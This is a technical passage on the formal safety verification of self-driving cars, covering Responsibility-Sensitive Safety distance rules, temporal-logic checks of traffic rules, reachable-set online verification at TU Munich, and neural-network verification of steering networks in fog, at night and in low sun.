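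The theorem takes the gap and the speeds as given, so it does not protect against perception failures like those in Tempe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing separately, and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate it, because at least two independent subsystems would have to miss the same object. If each subsystem made a dangerous mistake once in 30,000 hours and the mistakes were unrelated, both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But fog, or an object missing from both subsystems' training data, could make both fail at once, and the calculation would then greatly underestimate the risk.

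A proof about the rule also doesn't show that a car's software obeys it. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, considers this hard to prove for planners that contain machine learning, and suggests having a small, simple program check the safe distance while the complex planner drives. When the distance is about to become too short, this program hands control to a second simple program that carries out the proper response. Engineers then only need to verify the two simple programs, even if the planner is an end-to-end network. The guarantee covers only situations for which someone has written a rule, and in all others the car relies on the planner alone.

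### Checking the proofs by machine

Mobileye wrote its proofs for people to read, and people overlook mistakes in long proofs. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) rebuilt part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a program that checks every step of a proof about systems combining software decisions with continuous motion. They proved that cars obeying the rule don't collide lengthwise when one follows the other or when they approach head-on. In the head-on case, both drivers have to brake, and the safe distance is about 131 metres with the example values and b_min set to 4.

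They also proved that the distance d is no longer than necessary. If the cars begin even slightly closer together, some behaviour within the assumed limits leads to a crash. Anyone who thinks RSS is too cautious would therefore have to change its assumptions, because better mathematics could not shorten the distance.

Strauss and Mitsch also generated runtime monitors from the same model. These programs check while a car drives whether its behaviour still fits the proof. In one simulation, they gave the rear car a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when the proper response would still have prevented the crash that followed. They left the sideways rules for later work. A car has to stop before it can reverse, but it can drift left and then right without a pause, so the lengthwise proofs don't easily extend to sideways motion.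 Their model also leaves out tyre friction, which would make the equations of motion much harder to solve.

Other researchers have extended the rules to manoeuvres with a goal. A car that has to pull over on the hard shoulder could obey every distance rule and still never get there because other cars keep blocking the next lane. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a program logic for such cases. Each statement in the logic has the form "if this condition holds at the start, this driving program will finish, reach its goal and keep the car safe throughout". Engineers split the manoeuvre into stages and work backwards, so the conditions for stopping on the shoulder become the goal of the lane change before it, and so on back to the decision to pull over. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the logic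 to junctions, and *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) models the pull-over case in Event-B, a method that starts with a simple model and adds detail in steps.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates RSS in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, so that a computer can derive what follows from the rules. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the car. Delay matters a great deal for these functions because, in the 40-metre example, another tenth of a second of response time adds about 3 metres to the safe distance.

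### Who chooses the numbers?

The most common objection to RSS is that its guarantee depends on parameters nobody can know exactly. The rear car can't measure how hard the car in front can brake. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly raises the safe distance in the example from 40 to 65 metres, which is too long for traffic to flow normally. Assuming weak brakes shortens the distance, but the proof often won't apply because the front car can brake harder than assumed. A company that chooses its own values also sets its own standard of care, and therefore when someone else becomes responsible for a crash.

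Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that regulators should set the values, possibly with different ones for robots and humans. This is a good answer to the worry about companies judging themselves, and it makes the trade-off public, but it doesn't make the values correct. A regulator who set b_max at 8 metres per second squared would be deciding that harder braking is unreasonable, which doesn't establish how often it happens.

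So far, standards have settled which assumptions developers must consider more than what values to give them. Hasuo calls IEEE 2846 the most notable standards effort to draw on RSS. The finished standard, published in 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model should consider in common situations, such as how hard a vehicle ahead might brake. It doesn't set values for these assumptions or require developers to use RSS.

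Recorded traffic can help to choose RSS's parameter values. Hasuo cites values from a study that calibrated RSS on recordings of everyday driving: a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front. In the worked example, those values give a gap of 34 metres. Strauss and Mitsch mention another study of RSS parameters, on German motorways. Agreement with ordinary traffic is stronger evidence that people could accept a rule than that the rule is safe, because many drivers follow too closely without crashing.

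Slippery roads make the choice harder. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, while the front car is on dry tarmac and can brake at 8, the safe distance is about 95 metres. If both cars are on the same ice and neither can brake harder than 2, about 20 metres is enough. A car can't calculate which distance it needs just from detecting ice nearby, and one that always keeps 95 metres will drive very slowly in traffic.

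*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), co-authored by Koopman, concludes that such variability makes it hard to guarantee safety while leaving the car free enough to drive. Mobileye replies that the parameters can change with the weather. The 2019 paper develops a similar idea by dividing the operational design domain into small parts, each with its own limits, but the car may misjudge which part it is in. Using RSS in winter therefore requires evidence of how well the car judges the road surface, which a proof about distances cannot provide.

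### People the car can't see

RSS applies the same approach to pedestrians, with different values. For someone standing on a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a response time of half a second, and acceleration and braking of 2 metres per second squared. The person could move half a metre before stopping, so a car must be able to keep out of a circle of that radius around them. For someone running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of roughly 15 metres, although the formula gives about 5 metres with the same values.

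A child hidden behind a parked vehicle is a harder case. A car that allowed for a child coming out of every hidden spot at any possible speed could barely move. RSS therefore assumes a maximum reasonable speed for a hidden person. The car has to be ready for anyone coming out at up to that speed, and is not responsible for hitting someone who was moving faster.

How much this protects a child depends on the limit. Suppose a car passes a line of vehicles with 1.5 metres between them and its path, takes half a second to respond, and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. A child who comes out at speed *u* reaches the car's path after 1.5/*u* seconds. Ignoring the car's length, it can always either stop in time or get past first if its speed is at most

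8 × (1.5/*u* − 0.5) metres per second.

If the assumed top speed of a hidden child is 1 metre per second, a slow walk, the car may drive at 8 metres per second (18 mph). If it is 2 metres per second, a slow run, the car may drive at only 2 metres per second (about 4.5 mph). The Waymo car in Santa Monica was travelling at 17 mph when the girl ran out from the queue. On these invented figures, that speed would have been proper under the first assumption and much too fast under the second.

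Mobileye's answer to this objection is better than it may look, because the limits can depend on the place. A regulator could set a higher limit for how fast a child might run outside schools at drop-off time, and the formula would make cars slow down there. RSS would then turn a vague instruction to take care near schools into a speed that investigators could check. But someone has to choose that limit and decide how slowly traffic should move as a result.

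RSS's looser assumptions allow some crashes with hidden vehicles. At 30 metres per second, a car that brakes at 10 metres per second squared needs 45 metres to stop. To be able to stop for a stationary car hidden beyond the one in front, it would have to keep at least that far back, which is more than many motorway drivers do. RSS instead lets it assume that the driver in front is also keeping a safe distance. If that driver swerves around a stationary car at the last moment, the car behind may hit the stationary car without being responsible. The driver who swerved wasn't in the crash, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that there may be nobody in it to blame.

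Critics can still object that the basic distance is overcautious. Other drivers may be tempted to pull into a gap of 40 metres at 45 mph, and each time one does, the car has to drop back. A driver who cuts in too close is at fault under RSS, but that doesn't help the passengers of a car that keeps slowing down. Hasuo describes a proposal to let the car swerve as well as brake, which would shorten the required distance, but only when there is space beside the car. Committing to brake harder also shortens the gap, but makes emergency stops rougher. That seems acceptable for most drives, since a well-designed planner should rarely need the proper response.

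### From traffic law to a formula

The rules can also be used to check a drive that has already happened. Albert Rizaldi worked on this under Matthias Althoff at the Technical University of Munich. His *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2019) begins with the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to keep a "sufficient distance" to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front suddenly slows or stops. A computer can't check this until someone specifies the distance. Rizaldi criticises an earlier verification project for simply assuming 5 metres.

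Rizaldi first translates a rule from the German traffic code into temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, using placeholders for terms such as "safe distance". He then gives each placeholder an exact mathematical meaning and proves the definitions correct in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. Finally, a computer evaluates the formula on a recorded drive. Computer arithmetic rounds numbers, so Rizaldi replaces each exact number with a range certain to contain it, which prevents rounding errors from turning a violation into a pass.

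Many rules can be written with just four operators: G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues explain them in *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*. Many German motorway rules fit the pattern G(premise → conclusion), which means that whenever the premise is true, the conclusion must be true too.

The duty to keep a distance could be written simply as G(safe). But a driver would then break the rule whenever someone else cut in. A fairer version adds the proper response from RSS:

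G(unsafe → X(braking U safe)).

In words, whenever the gap is unsafe, the car must brake from the next step until the gap is safe. "Unsafe" means that the gap is shorter than d, and "braking" means slowing at a rate of at least 4 metres per second squared. If the log has an entry every half-second, X allows for the car's half-second response time. In the following invented log, the front car slows from 20 to 16 metres per second and the car behind reacts late.

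| Time (s) | Rear car (m/s) | Front car (m/s) | Gap (m) | Safe distance d (m) | Gap | Rear car braking? | Requirement met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 20 | 20 | 42.0 | 40.4 | Safe | No | Yes |
| 0.5 | 20 | 18 | 41.5 | 45.1 | Unsafe | No | **No** |
| 1.0 | 20 | 16 | 40.0 | 49.4 | Unsafe | No | Yes |
| 1.5 | 20 | 16 | 38.0 | 49.4 | Unsafe | Yes | Yes |
| 2.0 | 18 | 16 | 36.5 | 38.4 | Unsafe | Yes | Yes |
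| 2.5 | 16 | 16 | 36.0 | 28.4 | Safe | No | Yes |

At 0.0 seconds the gap is safe, so the rule requires nothing. At 0.5 seconds the gap is unsafe, so the car has to be braking at 1.0 seconds, but it isn't, and the requirement fails. The entry at 1.0 seconds passes, because from 1.5 seconds the car brakes until the gap is safe. A single failure makes the whole formula false, so the car broke the rule, although it never came within 36 metres of the vehicle ahead.

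Some versions of temporal logic also measure by how much a drive kept or broke a rule. Here the worst violation came at 1.5 seconds, when the gap was 11.4 metres too short. This measure would help engineers choose which of thousands of drives to investigate.

The format of the log affects the verdict. Judging by the speeds, the gap became unsafe at about 0.16 seconds, so the car should have been braking by 0.66, but counting from the first unsafe entry puts the deadline at 1.0. A car that started braking at 0.9 seconds would have passed despite being late. A log with ten entries a second would reduce that error to a tenth of a second, as long as the formula allowed five steps for the response instead of one. Recordings that stop at the moment of a crash cause another problem. If this log had ended at 2.0 seconds, it would never have shown the gap becoming safe again, and under a strict reading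 of "until" the formula would count violations even while the car was braking as it should.

### What a violation can tell an investigator

An investigator also has to choose which source of position data to check. If the log contains only the software's estimates, a car that never detected an obstacle can pass every test. The true positions have to come from somewhere else, such as raw sensor data or another vehicle's camera.

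Even accurate data can show that a car broke a rule without showing that the violation caused a crash. The late braking in the invented log caused no crash. In a real crash, a car might follow too closely and then be hit from the side by a lorry that would have hit it anyway. To establish whether the violation caused the crash, investigators need a counterfactual in which the car obeys the rule.

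*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a way to do this for simulated crashes. As in Waymo's NIEON comparison, a reference driver takes the tested car's place, while the dangerous vehicle keeps to its original path. The researchers mainly use a model based on the careful driver in UN Regulation 157, because it brakes gradually as a person would, and then repeat the check with RSS and a third model. If the three models give different results about who was at fault, the answer depends more on the chosen standard of care than on the crash, and an investigator should say so.

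Hasuo thinks clear rules like these would help manufacturers, who now face liabilities they can't predict. That is a reasonable aim, but it also gives manufacturers an interest in where the limits are set, and Mobileye wrote RSS. Courts don't have to accept compliance as proof of careful driving. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the result differently, to recheck the specification against accident data. If a car obeyed every formal rule and still hit someone, engineers should find out which assumption was wrong, whether about the other driver's braking, the grip of the road or the speed of a child.

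## Checking every planned manoeuvre on the road: reachable sets at TU Munich

RSS protects a car only in situations for which someone has written a distance rule. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich developed a more general check. Each time the car's planner proposes a path, a separate program works out everywhere other road users could legally go in the next few seconds. The car may follow the path only while it can still avoid all those places.

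This is online verification, in which the program does the proof during the drive and covers only the situation the car is in. The program is a kind of runtime monitor that checks the seconds ahead, whereas a simpler one might check whether the gap to the car in front is long enough now. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, tried an early version on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University. Christian Pek, a doctoral student at TUM and BMW, later added an emergency manoeuvre to every plan.

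### One planning cycle

A planner usually bases its path on what other road users will probably do. If the driver in the next lane will probably go straight on, for example, it plans a comfortable path for about the next ten seconds around that prediction. The verification program instead uses each road user's measured position and speed to compute a reachable set, which contains every state that road user could be in at a given time under stated assumptions. This set determines the area of road they might occupy.

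If people could do anything, these areas would soon cover the whole road and the car could never set off. In *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek (2020) therefore limits the areas by assuming that drivers and cyclists follow certain rules, taken mostly from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Under these rules, they don't reverse in their lane, leave the road or move into a lane for oncoming traffic. They keep a safe distance when they follow the car or merge in front of it. They may break the speed limit, but only by a chosen margin.

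The program then finds the last moment on the planned path at which the car can still reach safety, called the time-to-react. From there it plans a fail-safe manoeuvre, braking if that is enough and otherwise swerving into a neighbouring lane. The manoeuvre must avoid every area that other road users could occupy, and it must end in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place, which rules out the middle of a junction.

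If the program finds such a manoeuvre, the car follows the first part of the plan with the emergency ending attached. A moment later the planner proposes a new path and the check runs again. If the new path passes, it replaces the old one, so the car rarely has to carry out the emergency ending. If it fails, the car keeps to the last verified manoeuvre, including its emergency ending, until a later path passes.

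The proof is by induction, like the one for RSS. The car begins at a standstill and stays there if its first plan fails the check. Once a plan passes, the car always has a verified manoeuvre available, because it can still use the last verified one if a new plan fails. The planner could be an end-to-end network, as in the design Hasuo suggests for RSS.

### A cyclist ahead

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second behind a cyclist, with no room to overtake. The cyclist is 20 metres ahead, and the car's sensors measure the cyclist's speed as between 4 and 6 metres per second. The cyclist can speed up or brake at up to 2 metres per second squared and doesn't ride backwards. After *t* seconds, the cyclist has travelled at most 6*t* + *t*² metres. The minimum distance is 4*t* − *t*² metres for the first 2 seconds, by which time the slowest possible cyclist has stopped.

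| Time (s) | Cyclist's likely position (m) | Positions the cyclist could reach (m) | Front of the car (m) | Clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 25 | 23 to 27 | 10 | Yes |
| 2 | 30 | 24 to 36 | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | 35 | 24 to 47 | 30 | **No** |

The planned path, which holds the car at 10 metres per second, is clear at 1 and 2 seconds. It fails at 3 seconds, although the cyclist will probably be 5 metres ahead of the car by then. Checking only at whole seconds could miss a collision in between, so the program also computes sets for intervals of time. Between 1 and 2 seconds, the cyclist could be anywhere from 23 to 36 metres, and the car gets no further than 20.

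The car can still use the start of the plan. With a half-second delay and braking of 4 metres per second squared, it needs

0.5 × 10 + 10²/8 = 17.5 metres

to stop. In the worst case the cyclist stops at 24 metres, so the car must begin its fail-safe manoeuvre by 6.5 metres, which it reaches after 0.65 seconds. Before then it measures the cyclist's position again. If the cyclist is riding steadily at 5 metres per second, the worst-case stopping point moves forward too, and the deadline with it. By checking continually, the car can hold its speed for 1.3 seconds before it has to slow down.

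### Why the sets are deliberately too large

Computing the exact reachable set of a real vehicle takes too long to do on the road. Pek replaces each road user with a simpler model that can move more freely than a real car or bicycle. The resulting set, called an over-approximation, contains every position the road user could reach and perhaps some it could not, so a car that avoids the whole set also avoids the road user.

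An error in the other direction would break the proof. If the program put the cyclist's nearest stopping point at 25 metres instead of 24, the car could brake too late and hit a stationary cyclist at almost 3 metres per second. Putting it at 23 metres would only make the car brake a tenth of a second earlier. Engineers can also leave out a traffic rule without losing the guarantee, because the reachable sets then grow and the car becomes more cautious.

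Because of that caution, the ranges of possible positions could soon block every way through a busy junction. In the example, the range grows from 4 metres long after 1 second to 23 metres after 3. The method reduces this problem by requiring only the start of the plan and its emergency ending to avoid the sets, instead of the full ten seconds.

### From simulation to Munich traffic

The original study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. According to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, the researchers looked three to six seconds ahead and tested the program in simulations built from data they recorded on drives in Munich. Althoff reported that the program prevented accidents, brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies and did not make the car drive worse.

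Pek describes three recorded Munich scenes in detail. In one, the car wants to turn left across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane. For three seconds the program could not rule out a collision, so the car slowed to stop before the junction. Once a cyclist had passed, the program approved the turn. Pek then tried a planner that ignored all other traffic. The car still turned safely, but it used its fail-safe manoeuvres more often and braked at up to 6 metres per second squared. This is good evidence that the check can make up for a bad planner. But road users in a recording don't react to the car, so the test can't show how a driver behind would have coped with the sudden braking.

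In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff report 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, a planner chose random speeds and made the car swerve from side to side, and the car stopped just in front of a foam dummy vehicle. The car stayed safe in every experiment, and verification took between 13 and 26 milliseconds in the three they describe in detail. The experiments show that a real car can compute and perform the manoeuvres in time. They provide much less evidence that the reachable sets contain everything real people do, because Pek and Althoff simulated the movements of other vehicles and pedestrians.

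To find out how often the program would interfere in ordinary traffic, the researchers recorded a human driving a 17-kilometre route near Munich four times. The program then checked whether it would have approved what the driver was doing. On the drive with the most failures, 101 of 6,157 checks failed. Pek and Althoff examined each failure by hand.

| Reason the check failed | Number | Was it justified? |
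|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| The car's picture of its surroundings was too uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Yes |
| The program had no right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| The program failed to find a manoeuvre that existed | 14 | No |
| A vehicle drove off the edge of the map | 7 | No |

A failure rate of 1.6% amounts to about 23 seconds of fail-safe driving on a drive of about 23 minutes. More than half of the failures were unnecessary, most of them because the program had no right-of-way rules and allowed for oncoming drivers turning across the car's path. The proof still held without those rules, but a passenger would have experienced needless braking.

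The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. At the average speed of the drives, that means braking at about 2 metres per second squared, which most people would feel, although Pek and Althoff think passengers would not have noticed it immediately.

### Faster sets from a neural network

TUM researchers have since built a checker called the Supervisor for an autonomous race car. *Online Verification Enabling Approval of Driving Functions* presents it as a way to get approval for driving software that changes often or contains AI. A regulator could examine the checker once instead of every new version of the planner.

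Other researchers have tried to speed up the computation. Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, trained a neural network on a million examples from a conventional verification tool. Given the possible states of a vehicle and its controls, the network predicts the reachable set one step later. Each step took about 0.1 seconds, compared with more than 10 seconds for the conventional tool. In all 200 simulated tests, half with one vehicle and half with two, the network and the tool gave the same result on whether the situation was safe.

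However, the network's sets were slightly too small. By the fifth step, they left out an average of 5% of the conventional set in the one-vehicle tests and 3% in the two-vehicle tests. A car could avoid the network's set and still hit someone in the missing part, so the set is an accurate estimate but no longer proves that a manoeuvre is safe. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this could occasionally lead to a wrong result.

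Their 200 agreements can't replace the lost guarantee. By the same reasoning as for fatality-free miles, 200 tests without an error give 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1.5%. At that rate, a program that runs four checks a second would give a wrong verdict roughly every 17 seconds. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that would take many more tests.

The gain in speed also depends on what it is compared with. Fan and colleagues used a more detailed vehicle model than Pek and Althoff, whose program took an average of 20 milliseconds to predict the other road users' sets and 16 to plan the fail-safe manoeuvre. The two teams used different computers, but the TUM figures suggest that a simpler model can make verification fast enough while keeping the guarantee. Engineers could restore the guarantee for the neural network by enlarging its sets by its largest possible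 error, but they would first have to prove how large that error can be, which means verifying the network itself.

### When someone breaks the rules

The car can still hit a driver who runs a red light, even if the car is not at fault. Once a road user breaks a rule, the program stops applying that rule to them and computes a larger reachable set. But the last verified manoeuvre allowed only for legal behaviour, so the car may no longer have a safe manoeuvre available. In that case, the program tries to make the collision less severe.

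Another of Pek's Munich scenes shows how much depends on this assumption. A man looking at his phone walks along the pavement and then crosses in front of the car. Under Pek's rules, pedestrians don't cross in front of passing vehicles, but the researchers had removed that rule for this man in advance, so the car allowed for him crossing and slowed down. Pek suggests that a separate program could decide when to remove the rule. The guarantee would then depend on predicting who is about to break the law, and reachable sets were meant to avoid that kind of guess.

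Uber's software made a similar assumption about crosswalks in Tempe. But Elaine Herzberg was already on the road more than five seconds before the crash, so a program that had tracked her correctly could have dropped that assumption in time.

Some of the limits are assumptions rather than laws. In their experiments, Pek and Althoff assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres per second. A nine-year-old can easily run faster, so the girl in Santa Monica might have left her reachable set. Raising the limit would protect children better, but it would also make cars slow down beside every pavement.

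The car may have to break a rule itself to avoid a crash. In one of the BMW experiments, it swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated vehicle that had cut in and braked. Mehdipour and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on how far self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road, including when some rules take priority.

### When the car misses someone

Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. The program can allow for an obstacle's uncertain position or speed by starting from a larger set, but it computes no set for a person the sensors have missed, so it may approve a path through them. In San Francisco, the Cruise car's software placed the woman beside the car when she was in front of it. A check that relied on that incorrect position could have approved the manoeuvre that dragged her.

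A wrong label can cause similar errors, because the limits on movement depend on the type of road user. The program assumes that a static obstacle stays where it is. If the perception system had given it Uber's mistaken prediction that Herzberg was static, her reachable set would never have grown into the car's lane.

Even perfect sensors can miss a person hidden behind a parked vehicle. Engineers could compute a reachable set for an imaginary pedestrian at the edge of each hidden area, but as with RSS, someone would have to choose that pedestrian's top speed.

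### When the car can't do what the model assumes

The fail-safe manoeuvre works only if the real car can follow it. In the cyclist example, the program assumes braking of 4 metres per second squared. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2, a car that starts the manoeuvre at the last permitted moment will hit the stopped cyclist at about 7 metres per second, because the weak braking shows up in the measurements too late for the car to stop.

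A car never follows its planned path exactly, but small deviations are easier to handle. Engineers can add a margin around every obstacle or compute the car's own reachable set along the path. Pek and Althoff mention both solutions but leave them to other work. Their BMW followed its fail-safe manoeuvres well enough in the experiments, which supports the model for that car under those conditions, but worn tyres or a wet road would require separate evidence.

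### What failed checks could tell an investigator

Pek and Althoff claim that if a verified car is in a collision, they can prove that someone else broke the traffic rules. That follows only if the car detected everyone, the car moved as the model predicted, and the programmed limits match the law. A manufacturer that used the argument after a crash would need to prove all three.

If the car stored every set, every planned path and the reason for each failed check, an investigator could compare these records with the true positions of everyone involved in a crash. If the program had no set for the person the car hit, perception probably missed them. If the person was outside their set, they may have broken a rule, or the limits may have been too strict. If they were inside it, the car probably left its verified path, unless the checking program had a bug.

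The time-to-react would be especially useful because it is the last moment when the program could guarantee an escape. After the Cruise crash, Exponent had to calculate the last possible moment to brake. A time stored during the drive would not rely on hindsight, although it would still depend on what the car had detected. Because the sets are too large, an escape might still have existed after that time.

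A list of failures without causes could mislead an investigator, who couldn't tell whether a failure came from a driver following too closely or from software that lacked right-of-way rules. Engineers could sort failures by cause long before a crash. They might find, for example, that the program repeatedly rejected safe plans at one junction because of a gap in the map.

Zhao and colleagues expect formal methods to make liability easier to trace, but they rate the models as less realistic than simulation or road tests. An investigator should therefore check the model's limits before relying on its result. The records also can't show why the planner proposed a dangerous path. If the planner is an end-to-end network, investigators still need to run replays with altered inputs to find out.

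## Proving properties of a steering network

The TU Munich program checks the paths that a planner proposes, whatever software the planner contains. In neural-network verification, a program analyzes the network itself, using the network's trained settings to calculate limits that the output can't exceed for any input in a stated set. An attribution map describes only the network's response to a single image.

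Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied this method to networks that steer a simulated car. They asked whether fog, darkness or low sun could make the networks steer the car out of its lane, including at strengths at which nobody had driven it.

### Bounding a small network by hand

The steering networks consist of weighted sums and ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Two ReLUs are enough to show how verification works:

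y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x from −1 to 1.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, carries a range of values through one operation at a time. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and the second between 0 and 1. Their difference therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too wide, because y stays between 0 and 1. To reach −1, x would have to be −1 in the first ReLU and 1 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it doesn't track that both ReLUs receive the same x.

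Splitting the range at zero and keeping x as a symbol gives the exact answer. When x is between −1 and 0, the second ReLU is zero, so y = x + 1, which runs from 0 to 1. When x is between 0 and 1, both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, so y = (x + 1) − x = 1. Splitting alone is not enough, because interval arithmetic still gives a range of 0 to 2 for y when x is between 0 and 1.

Bound propagation keeps x as a symbol throughout and encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Over this range, ReLU(x) is never below the line x and never above the line (x + 1)/2. The first ReLU is x + 1, because its input is never negative. So y is at most (x + 1) − x = 1 and at least (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2, which is never below 0. These limits give the exact range again, without a split. They depend on the choice of lines, and with a flat line at zero as the lower limit for ReLU(x), the upper limit for y would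 be 2 instead of 1.

### How large a network can tools verify?

In a large network, straight lines rarely give the exact range, and splitting soon takes a lot of computation. Every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative doubles the number of possible cases, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion. In 2017 Guy Katz and his colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and no known method for NP-complete problems avoids exponential growth in computing time in the worst case. Many practical cases are easier, because most ReLU inputs keep the same sign when the network's input varies only a little.

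A tool can also stop early. Its bound is still correct but may be too wide to prove the property. If it is too wide, the property stays undecided unless someone finds an input that breaks the limit.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the current tools. α,β-CROWN, the winner among the 13 listed, adjusts the straight lines to tighten its bounds and splits the problem where the bounds remain too wide. One set of problems uses VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million adjustable settings. But a tool that can load such a network may still prove very little about it, because the difficulty depends heavily on how much the input may vary. Ladner and colleagues still call neural-network verification an open problem. The survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*,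 by Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), describes most realistic, state-of-the-art perception networks as too large to verify.

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, so rounding adds a smaller difficulty, which Rizaldi also had to allow for when checking traffic rules. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a rule only within a small tolerance, so two tools could in principle give opposite answers and both count as correct. The organisers tightened the rule for accepting counterexamples in 2026 but acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

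### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

Ghalan and colleagues trained four networks in the CARLA driving simulator. Each network turned images from a front camera into steering commands, while an ordinary controller held the speed at 20 mph. Two networks drove a highway loop and two drove an urban arterial road. On each road, one network had been trained only in clear conditions, and the other had also been trained in fog, at night and in low sun.

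The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. To keep them small, the researchers trained a larger "teacher" network on each road and then trained smaller ones to copy it. But on the arterial road, the larger copy had almost as many ReLUs as its teacher, which had about 107,000.

The simulator then rendered pairs of images from the same camera position, one clear and one in fog, at night or in low sun. The set for verification contained every blend of the two:

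image(*s*) = clear image + *s* × (changed image − clear image), for *s* from 0 to 1.

The smallest images had 84 × 28 pixels in three colours, or 7,056 numbers, but the blend has only one unknown, *s*. Verifiers more often let every pixel vary independently by a small amount. Ghalan and colleagues object that a set of images defined this way, if large enough to include a night scene, would also contain images no camera could produce.

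They divided the range of *s* into 16 pieces at each camera position and ran CROWN, a bound-propagation method, on each piece. The arterial road had 133 positions, so each case needed 2,128 bounds. Computing them took a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as driving the case once in simulation. With only four pieces per position, one case's bound was 1.07 times the limit. Adjusting the straight lines, as the competition winner does, took far longer and tightened the bounds very little.

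The steering limit comes from the car's motion. The car had 0.668 metres to spare on each side of its lane. If the steering is wrong by a constant angle *δ*, in radians, the car turns steadily away from the lane's direction. After *T* seconds at speed *v*, with wheelbase *L*, it has drifted sideways by about

*v*²*T*²*δ*/(2*L*) metres.

The researchers used a speed of 8.94 metres per second, a wheelbase of 3.005 metres and a time of 1.85 seconds, which makes the drift 45.5*δ* metres. An error of 0.0147 radians (0.84 degrees) therefore uses up the whole margin. This error is 0.0120 of the network's maximum steering angle of 70 degrees.

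For each case, they averaged the change in steering over all the positions on the lap. They called the case "certified" if their bound showed that this average could not exceed 0.0120 in either direction, even with the worst value of *s* at every position. The term does not imply regulatory approval.

| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained in clear conditions | Stayed in lane; certified | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified |
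| Highway, trained in all four conditions | Stayed in lane; certified | Stayed in lane; certified | Stayed in lane; certified |
| Arterial, trained in clear conditions | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified |
| Arterial, trained in all four conditions | Stayed in lane; not certified | Stayed in lane; not certified | Stayed in lane; certified |

The car stayed in its lane in all five certified cases. It also stayed in its lane in fog and at night on the arterial road, but the network failed the check in both cases. For each, the researchers found blends, with a different strength at each position, that pushed the average over the limit, to 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night, so even a verifier with tighter bounds could not have certified them. The simulated laps missed these blends because each lap used the same strength of fog or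 darkness throughout. Real fog can be patchy, though it would take an unlucky pattern to push the steering the same way at every position.

### Why a steering bound is not a bound on the car's path

Ghalan and colleagues also claim to have found failures between the test cases. On the arterial road, full-strength fog changed the average steering of the network trained in clear conditions by 0.69 times the limit, and full-strength low sun changed it by 0.37 times the limit. A check at full strength alone would therefore have certified the network for both conditions. At intermediate strengths, the changes rose to 1.01 and 1.87 times the limit.

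The researchers say this explains why the car left its lane on every lap in those two conditions. But the car drove those laps at full strength, where the average was within the limit, so the laps are evidence against using the average as a measure of safety. The researchers leave driving at the intermediate strengths to future work.

The average can hide a dangerous error in one place. If the steering error were four times the limit around one of the 133 positions and zero everywhere else, the average would be only 3% of the limit. The positions are eight control steps apart, or 1.6 seconds of driving, and an error of that size lasting 1.85 seconds would carry the car about 2.7 metres sideways by the drift formula. The researchers first tried judging each network by its worst single image, but that rejected networks that drove well.

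The certificate has two other gaps. The verifier checks only one control step in eight. It also measures changes relative to the network's own steering in clear conditions, which may already be poor. With the arterial network trained in all four conditions, the car drifted up to 1.30 feet from the lane centre in clear conditions and up to 2.19 feet, the full margin, in low sun, a condition the researchers certified.

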